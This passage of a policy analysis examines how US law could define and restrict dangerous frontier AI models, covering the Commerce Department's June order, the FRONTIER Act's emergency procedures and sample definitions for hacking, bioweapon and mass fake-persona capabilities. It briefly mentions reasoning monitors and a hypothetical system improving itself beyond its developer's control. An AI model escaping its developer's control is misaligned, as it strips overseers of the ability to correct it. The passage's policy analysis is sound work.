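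The department could help outsiders judge the decision while it still matters by publishing its reasons within about a week. It could describe the capability that worries it, the harm it expects and how the model compares with others already available. It could keep the details of how to get around the safeguards in a classified annex, because publishing them would help attackers. Six days after the order, four House members asked for much of this information, including whether other public models had the same capability and what would lead the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later proposed the FRONTIER Act.

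If the danger lasts, officials should convert the letter into a list entry that applies to every company. US rules already contain a temporary category, 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggests using for AI models. The department publishes a description of the item, and the entry normally lapses after a year unless officials extend it or move the item to a permanent one. In January 2020 the department used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and any company could check its own product against the description.

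Converting the order into a general entry would also test the original decision. An entry covering every model with a known weakness in its safeguards would restrict most of the industry, while one limited to models whose weakness gives attackers substantially more help than existing tools might not have included Fable. The department would have had to choose a standard to draft either entry, but it could send a letter to one company without choosing one.

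These limits would still have allowed Lutnick to send his letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Expiry and conversion would have made no difference, because he withdrew the order after 18 days. They would matter more for a restriction that lasted for months or that the department kept in force as a threat.

They also leave a further problem, which is what the government may ask for in return for lifting an order. Under the June 2 executive order, sharing a model with the government before release is voluntary. Yet Kessler told the House committee that companies now understand that the bureau can restrict their models if they stay outside that process. A catch-all used in this way would turn a voluntary arrangement into a compulsory one without any new law. (Pending bills would create separate procedures for emergency orders.)

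Congress could require that the conditions for lifting a letter address the danger named in the letter. Under that rule, the department could have insisted on Anthropic's new filter and on testing it. It could not have required the computing power for government research that Anthropic also promised on June 30, though the company could still have offered it.

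## Who may change the definition and who may restrict a model

In its June order, the Commerce Department both decided what made a model dangerous enough to restrict and restricted two models from one company. A law can separate these powers by having one body amend the definition for every developer and another apply it to particular models. The two powers need different limits because a bad amendment can do damage for years before anyone corrects it, while a mistaken order does damage at once.

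### Who may amend the definition

| Design | Who makes the change | Direction | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | Thresholds can only rise | A court, or a new statute |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, by joint resolution | Either | Either chamber, or the President's veto |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Either | Parliament or the Council of member states, usually within three months |
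| US temporary export category | Commerce Department, if the State and Defense departments agree | Adds items | Expiry after a year, unless officials renew the entry |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with reasons. Any increase in the thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. The Under Secretary could not change the definition of catastrophic risk.

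A threshold that can only be raised keeps ordinary models exempt as computation gets cheaper, but it can't be lowered when algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029, a quarter of the bill's threshold. An Under Secretary who foresaw this would have to ask Congress for a new law. In its June framework, Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, warned that the computation needed for dangerous models may fall, and proposed that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

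Fixing the main definition also shifts discretion to the definitions of subsidiary terms. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for a "substantial modification", a change that requires a model's developer to publish a new report. If those criteria covered minor features, a company could have to publish a new report for adding voice input to a chatbot.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal leaves the most control with Congress, because a new definition of the systems it covers would need a joint resolution. Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the President's signature, so changing the definition this way is no faster than passing a new statute.

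The European Commission can act sooner, and either Parliament or the Council can veto its change. Congress cannot give each of its chambers the same veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court barred a single chamber from overturning an agency's decision. The European veto is hard to use. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to add some gas and nuclear power plants to the EU's list of sustainable investments. Opponents in Parliament won 278 votes for a veto but needed 353.

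A federal law also determines whether states may keep their own definitions. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. If the federal definition then missed a danger, California could not cover it with a new reporting rule. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei has since conceded that the section overriding state law in Anthropic's leaked draft was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

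### How well the checks have worked

Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before finalizing it. This process was an effective check on the 2015 intrusion-software plan because almost 300 comments revealed problems that officials had not foreseen. It cannot work on a text that outsiders cannot read, such as the government's unpublished framework for testing models. Conner lists who has access to that framework among the open questions.

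Consultation is also slow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Khan defends consultation anyway, because an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always exposed to influence from the companies that know the technology best, and open consultation makes that influence easier to see and contest.

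Expert advisers can improve wording, as Katie Moussouris did for the American delegation that renegotiated the intrusion-software entry. But they help only if officials have to listen to them. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licensing auditors, but it doesn't require one for raising a threshold or restricting a model. The EU's scientific panel has a stronger role because it can formally alert the Commission to a model it believes poses a systemic risk.

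Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2001 Congress put them on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of those permanent. One of the other two, which the NSA had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Officials can also get around an expiry date. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Officials have likewise renewed the temporary export entry they created in 2020 for satellite-image software.

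An expiry date is therefore most effective when renewal requires new evidence and officials have no other power they could use instead. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are designed to meet both conditions.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. An order would go through these steps:

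1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
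3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

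Congress would receive each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the risk had passed. An order could also be narrow. If a model's hacking ability were the problem, the Secretary could restrict that function only for unverified customers.

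This is a large improvement on an is-informed letter with no end date and few stated reasons. The main gap is that courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so they could never review a provisional order that lapsed or ended before then. The June order lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a Secretary could impose the same restriction, withdraw it after 18 days in exchange for promises from the company, and never have to defend it in court.

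The bill exempts claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. But a company that accused the Secretary of using a valid power to punish its speech would be challenging the order, not the section, so it might have to wait. Anthropic won its case against the Department of War in August on that kind of claim. Judges are reluctant to read a law as closing the courts to constitutional complaints, so they might interpret the bar narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing urgent motions from the first day.

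Supporters can reply that 45 days is short and that a judge who suspends an order too early could let a catastrophe happen. That is a reason for judges to be cautious, but it does not explain why no judge should see the evidence, especially since the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses presides over the hearing in the second step.

The Secretary could also avoid the requirement for technical evidence. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the question, and it does not require the Secretary to publish any.

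Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise, an order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Suppose the developer had used the restricted model to write practice sentences for a small translation program. If the developer trained the program after receiving the order, the order would cover it too, even though the program cannot design a pathogen. Drafters could fix this by covering only derived models that keep the dangerous capability.

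The last protection, exclusivity, would bar any federal official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so. But the rule covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. The June letter cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, so officials could argue that a similar letter fell outside the rule, and a court would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

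### What Anthropic and Amodei proposed

Anthropic's June framework would put a court at the beginning of the process. It offered legislators three safeguards to choose from or combine:

1. The agency must sue to obtain a remedy, with fast or temporary measures for imminent risks.
2. The agency may act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. The violations are missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator of significant catastrophic risk.
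3. The agency must hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and a developer can seek expedited court review.

The equal-treatment rule addresses the main complaint about the June order, which restricted Fable while officials did not restrict comparable models. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule, though a court might find unexplained favouritism arbitrary.

The second safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", moves much of the judgement from officials to evaluators. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a criminal group is using a model to plan an attack with a pathogen, but the evaluator has already cleared the model. The agency could not act on that knowledge until the evaluator or the developer changed its assessment. But if a developer had not published a report, the agency could ask a court to bar its next model, even if that model was harmless. Anthropic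 recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

By contrast, OpenAI's June blueprint, as Khan describes it, would require the government's testing centre to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let the centre block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents a dangerous-capability definition from becoming a release ban, but it also means that nobody in government could use the evaluation to stop a model that had failed it.

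Amodei's proposals have widened since June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a power to block or reverse their release. He limited that power to the four risks named in Anthropic's framework and called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a general pause but set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to the investor Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), the government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A qualified agency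 could also block models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train" because blocking would not require an imminent risk.

According to Parekh, the tests would cover "national security risks" as well as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. That category is much more open-ended than any of the four June categories, since officials have used national security to justify limits on published ciphers and on a company's contract terms. If a law used the phrase without defining it, the defined process would protect developers from sudden decisions but not from a broad reading of the phrase.

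### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but shares Sacks's worry and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

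Anthropic plainly has an interest, because rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or that restrict downloadable models, could protect its sales. It had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the November essay, and its share price was up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

How well the charge fits depends on the rule. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would take at most 3% of that spending, which is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build the next one would probably slow the leading companies most. Requiring a licence to train a model is more worrying, because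 a new company would need official approval before it had a product to sell, while the established companies would know the officials and have helped design the tests.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Judging by the gap between 14 days and 60, a company might wait much longer if its rivals had to do the same.

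Anthropic also has an interest that fits the charge less well. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) points out that Amodei wants to give regulators more power only months after the administration targeted his company. A company that has been targeted under a catch-all power benefits from equal treatment, published reasons and access to a court. Its competitors would benefit too, as would the public if officials abused the power.

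Capture can also make a definition too narrow. Companies with expert staff can persuade an agency that a new danger does not meet the threshold, just as the companies that opposed SB 53 won changes from the legislature. A closed list reduces their influence over the agency but makes lobbying Congress more valuable. Khan recommends that the government develop its own expertise so that officials do more than approve what companies propose.

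### Fast officials or a closed list

The case for giving an agency broad discretion is that it can act faster than Congress. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can go from a toy to a system of national importance. Events in 2026 support him. By June, two months after Anthropic held back Mythos, the government was restricting models itself. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to respond. Democrats will control both chambers from January and are preparing a broad AI bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

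The state definitions of catastrophic risk already included cyberattacks and loss of control, so those events do not show that every list was out of date. The federal government lacked a procedure for acting on these risks, and the FRONTIER Act could supply one without letting anyone add new categories. The argument for discretion to add categories is stronger for automated AI research, which the statutes do not name.

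A closed list also has advantages that faster updates cannot replace. It gives developers certainty, stops officials from adding a category because they dislike a company, and requires legislators to vote in public for each expansion.

A rough calculation shows how much an expiry date can change the comparison. Suppose a new kind of danger appears every two years. If Congress takes three years to list each one, the law will be missing 1.5 dangers on average (0.5 a year × 3 years). An agency that takes six months will be missing only 0.25. But suppose the agency also adds one unjustified category every four years. If each lasts five years, the list will contain 1.25 of them on average, and the agency's total errors will equal those of Congress. If unjustified categories lapse after one year, that figure falls to 0.25 and the total to 0.5. (All these rates are invented, and the sum treats a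 missed danger and a needless restriction as equally bad.)

Expiry dates lose their benefit if officials renew every entry automatically, as the history of export controls suggests they might. The benefit also depends on keeping entries that cover real dangers, and Congress may be too slow to make those entries permanent before they expire. Requiring a new published finding, open to challenge in court, for each renewal would address both problems better than relying on Congress to vote in time.

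Reporting duties and release bans can also have different amendment rules. An agency could add a capability to a reporting list after a short consultation, since a mistake there would do little harm. Only Congress could permanently add a capability to the grounds for blocking a model, but the agency could add one temporarily. The temporary addition would apply to every developer and lapse unless new evidence supported it. For example, automated research could go on the reporting list now. If the agency later found a system improving itself beyond its developer's control, it could temporarily add that capability to the grounds for blocking a model without waiting three years for a vote.

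## Three sample definitions, drafted and tested

Anyone who adds a capability to the grounds for blocking a model has to define it in terms that evaluators can apply. The drafts below cover hacking, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not finished statutory text.

Each draft starts as one loose sentence and gains six clauses. The clauses name the act, set a measurable level, state the baseline for measuring uplift, require a severe harm, list exclusions, and bar viewpoint or subject matter as a criterion.

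In these examples, a developer may not release a model that meets any of the three definitions until safeguards bring it below the threshold. Giving the model to outside testers does not count as release. California's law has a similar exception for third parties that mainly develop or evaluate a model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Offensive cyber capability

Loose version: *A model has offensive cyber capability if it can help someone find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.*

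Almost any model that can read code fits this sentence. The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is the revised definition.

| Clause | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries out a network intrusion from first access to full control, without human direction but with any tools that attackers can easily get. | Models that only explain attacks or suggest repairs | Misses a model that does the hardest step but needs a person for the rest |
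| It succeeds on at least 20 of 50 fully updated test networks, spending no more than $10,000 on each. | Models that can break into only outdated or badly run systems | Leaves organisations with outdated systems exposed |
| That is at least 10 more networks than attackers could take with software and models that anyone can already download. | Models that add little to existing tools | One strong downloadable model can free every later model from the rule |
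| The ability creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. | Models useful only for vandalism or petty theft | Misses thousands of small attacks whose losses add up |
| Finding, reporting or repairing flaws does not count by itself, and neither does helping people reach blocked websites. | Many defensive tools and censorship-circumvention tools | Protects some tools whose flaw reports could guide an attacker |
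| Evaluators may not count the viewpoint or subject of anything the model writes. | Political tests added to a security score | Almost nothing, since an intrusion succeeds or fails whatever the model's opinions |

Requiring a complete intrusion makes the largest difference. Under OpenAI's explanation of its "High" cyber threshold, a model can qualify by developing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. That wording covers a dangerous model earlier, but it also covers a defender's tool that writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

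Whether a model reaches the required score depends partly on chance. A model with a true success rate of 40% would take at least 20 of the 50 networks in about 55% of tests. It would do so in about 8% of tests if its true rate were 30%, and in about 94% if it were 50%. A developer could therefore repeat the test until its model fell short, so the rule should fix the number of runs in advance and count them all.

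Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This caution is sensible for a company judging its own product, but in a law it would let officials block a model that had never reached the score. The draft therefore leaves it out, even though this means missing some dangerous models.

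The baseline clause needs to guard against a race to the bottom. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A law could copy this by reducing the required safeguards in stages instead of removing them all at once.

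### Biological-weapons capability

Loose version: *A model has biological-weapons capability if it has advanced knowledge of dangerous pathogens.*

| Clause | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model guides people through producing or releasing a biological weapon. | General knowledge of biology | Evaluators cannot safely test the act itself and must use harmless stand-in tasks |
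| With its help, the share of novices who complete all the stand-in tasks rises by at least 15 percentage points. | Models that help novices only slightly | Misses a rise from 10% to 20%, which doubles the number who succeed, and misses models that help only experts |
| The comparison group has the internet and the best AI models that anyone can already download. | Help that nobody can withdraw | A major open release may require a new trial, which is slow and expensive |
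| The weapon could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. | Minor toxins | Misses repeated small attacks |
| Teaching, published facts and research on vaccines or treatments do not count, unless the model turns them into help that meets the conditions above. | Tutors and most medical research tools | Leaves some vaccine developers unsure whether their model qualifies |
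| Evaluators may count whether the work succeeds, but not the model's views or the mere fact that it discusses pathogens. | Scores based on how many "sensitive" questions a model answers | Rules out quick question-and-answer tests as proof |

A complete ban on subject matter would not work here because evaluators have to set tasks in biology, so the last clause only stops them from treating the topic as evidence of danger.

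Companies choose different baselines. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI models of 2023, a later baseline than OpenAI's. Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable. The draft uses only a current baseline because it is meant for release decisions alone.

Anthropic's revision of its threshold for new kinds of weapon narrowed one part of the definition and widened another. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The damage had to be potentially "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to track the danger more closely.

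The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a model only if it can replace scarce human expertise. The model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes to complete the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that saved such a team a month of reading might have counted as significant help under the February wording, but it would not meet the current test. However, the current test includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, which fell short of the February wording.

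The sample definition would miss this danger, because a trial with novices cannot show whether a model replaces a leading specialist. Evaluators also cannot ask a team to design a new pathogen as a test. A separate definition for expert teams would have to rely more on judgement, which would give officials more discretion.

### Large-scale manipulation

Loose version: *A model has manipulation capability if it can influence what large numbers of people believe.*

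| Clause | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs many invented people who appear to be independent of one another. | Speeches, advertisements, satire and open argument | Misses a popular chatbot whose owner secretly slants its answers |
| At least 400 of 500 such accounts survive for 30 days on a mock social network with human moderators. | Crude spam | Results may not carry over to a real platform |
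| That is at least 150 more accounts than existing software and downloadable models can keep running. | Help that spammers already have | May remove every frontier model, if small models do the job as well |
| The ability creates a risk of the same deaths, injuries or damage as in the cyber definition. | Fake fan clubs and product reviews | Probably misses most political operations |
| Labelled fiction, games, moderator training and a lone writer's pseudonym do not count. | Novelists, game designers and dissidents | An operator could put the label where few readers look |
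| The test accounts discuss an invented brand of shoes, and evaluators may not count viewpoint or subject. | Judgements about politics | Skill at promoting shoes may not predict skill at posing as voters |

The severe-harm clause is the weak point. A network of invented voters might help change an election result, but it would rarely create a foreseeable risk of 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

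Replacing that clause with harm to "democratic processes", a phrase from the EU code, would fit the danger better, but officials would then have to decide which kinds of influence harm democracy. A drafter could instead require that the accounts reach a million people in the month before a national vote. Investigators could count those people, but many might scroll past without reading, and the number would depend more on the platform than on the model.

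### Eight cases

For this test, suppose that each case is a specialised model with only the abilities its description implies.

| Case | Loose versions | Final versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that finds and patches flaws | Covered as cyber | Depends on whether it can complete intrusions when combined with ordinary attack tools |
| Censorship-circumvention tool | Covered as cyber, because it gets past a network's filter | Not covered |
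| Agent that breaks into networks unaided | Covered as cyber | Covered, if it meets the score, baseline and harm clauses |
| Vaccine-design assistant | Covered as biological | Not covered, unless it also gives novices enough help with weapons work |
| Tutor explaining published virology | Covered as biological | Not covered |
| Political satire generator | Covered as manipulation | Not covered |
| Model that criticises the government | Covered as manipulation | Not covered |
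| Service running thousands of fake personas | Covered as manipulation | Probably not covered, because it fails the severe-harm clause |

The loose versions cover everything, including the tutor and the satirist. The final versions are more precise but protect less, and the fake-persona service falls outside a definition written with it in mind.

A real frontier model might be able to do all eight jobs. If it could break into networks, the cyber definition would delay the whole model, including its ability to write satire, until the developer disabled or restricted the intrusion function.

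### The cases that stay hard

The flaw-finding tool is the hardest case because a defender and an attacker both begin by looking for a flaw and writing an exploit to check that it is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker uses the exploit.

The number of flaws involved can be very large. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about a month. The main limit on progress became how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Suppose maintainers can fix 200 flaws a week. The last of 10,000 would then stay open for 50 weeks. If an attacker with a similar model rediscovered one in 20, that would yield 500 flaws to try, many of them still open. (The repair and rediscovery rates are invented.)

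*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that attack and defence need not share a performance scale. This complicates one possible answer, which is to exempt a model that is better at patching than at attacking. A model might find 1,000 flaws and write good patches for 950 of them. A company that installed the patches would be much safer, but an attacker could use the same 1,000 flaws against every company that had not. A single score for the model cannot show which effect is larger.

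The choice of test conditions matters more. A model that finds software flaws may be unable to complete an intrusion when tested by itself, and so fall outside the definition, even though a criminal could combine it with ordinary attack software. The draft therefore requires evaluators to give the model those tools during the test, as OpenAI and Google do when they measure what an attacker could achieve. The drawback is that the best defensive models will probably meet the definition.

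Controlled access can lessen that drawback for models that run on the developer's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about model access. Anthropic released Mythos Preview first to selected industry partners and open-source developers. The company expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but warns that careless releases could help attackers in the short term.

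Developers can also watch how people use a model. For Astra, OpenAI uses monitors that read the model's reasoning and trigger a security response to high-risk activity. Access lists tend to favour organisations the developer already knows, so a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may wait longer for access than a bank. None of these controls works on a downloaded model, so a model that passes the intrusion test should face a stricter rule if its developer wants to publish the weights.

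The vaccine-design assistant is a somewhat easier case. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes a significant economic difference between making biological weapons and using hacking agents. Someone who misuses the assistant still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas an attacker with a flaw-finding agent needs little more than computing power. The developer may also be able to remove only the dangerous help. Companies that sign the European Commission's code recognise that preserving useful biomedical abilities this way takes more technical effort than a blunter restriction.

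The final definition excludes the circumvention tool by name. Without that exclusion, a government that censors the internet could call the tool an attack on its network. The exclusion covers only reaching blocked websites, so a developer could not use it to protect a model that also took over the censor's computers.

### Does any definition of manipulation pass?

One could reasonably argue that the draft on false identities passes. It doesn't cover satirists or critics of the government, and evaluators can apply it without judging anyone's politics. A gate would also apply before the damage is done, while most laws against the operators apply afterward. Supporters could accept a looser harm clause in order to act in time.

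The argument against using the definition to block releases is stronger. With the severe-harm clause, the definition misses the fake-persona service. Without that clause, it can delay a useful model over a harm that nobody has measured. Withholding a frontier model may also not stop an operation, as suggested by the earlier finding that training can make small models about as persuasive as large ones. The deception is just as wrong when it is done with a weak model or by paid writers.

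Fraud law works well for part of the problem because it can apply to a fake investment adviser without restricting a political speechwriter. The largest automated frauds do not need a separate manipulation category, since SB 53 already lists theft by an unsupervised model.

Impersonation law can cover an account that pretends to be a real mayor or doctor. But thousands of fake accounts posing as local residents may take no money and copy no real person, so fraud and impersonation laws could both miss them. Legislators could fill this gap by prohibiting anyone from running more than, say, 100 accounts that pose as independent people while hiding their common control. The rule should cover advertising as well as politics, because a rule limited to political topics would be harder to defend in court. Like the draft definition, it would need to exclude fiction, games and research.

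Manipulation is therefore better handled by laws on fraud, impersonation and hidden coordination than by a release gate. Without the severe-harm clause, the draft could still support a duty to test models and report the results. Suppose those reports showed that a new model kept 400 of its 500 accounts running while the best downloadable model kept 50. If investigators also tied such a network to deaths or losses on the scale set in the cyber definition, the case for a gate would be much stronger, because withholding the model might prevent serious harm.
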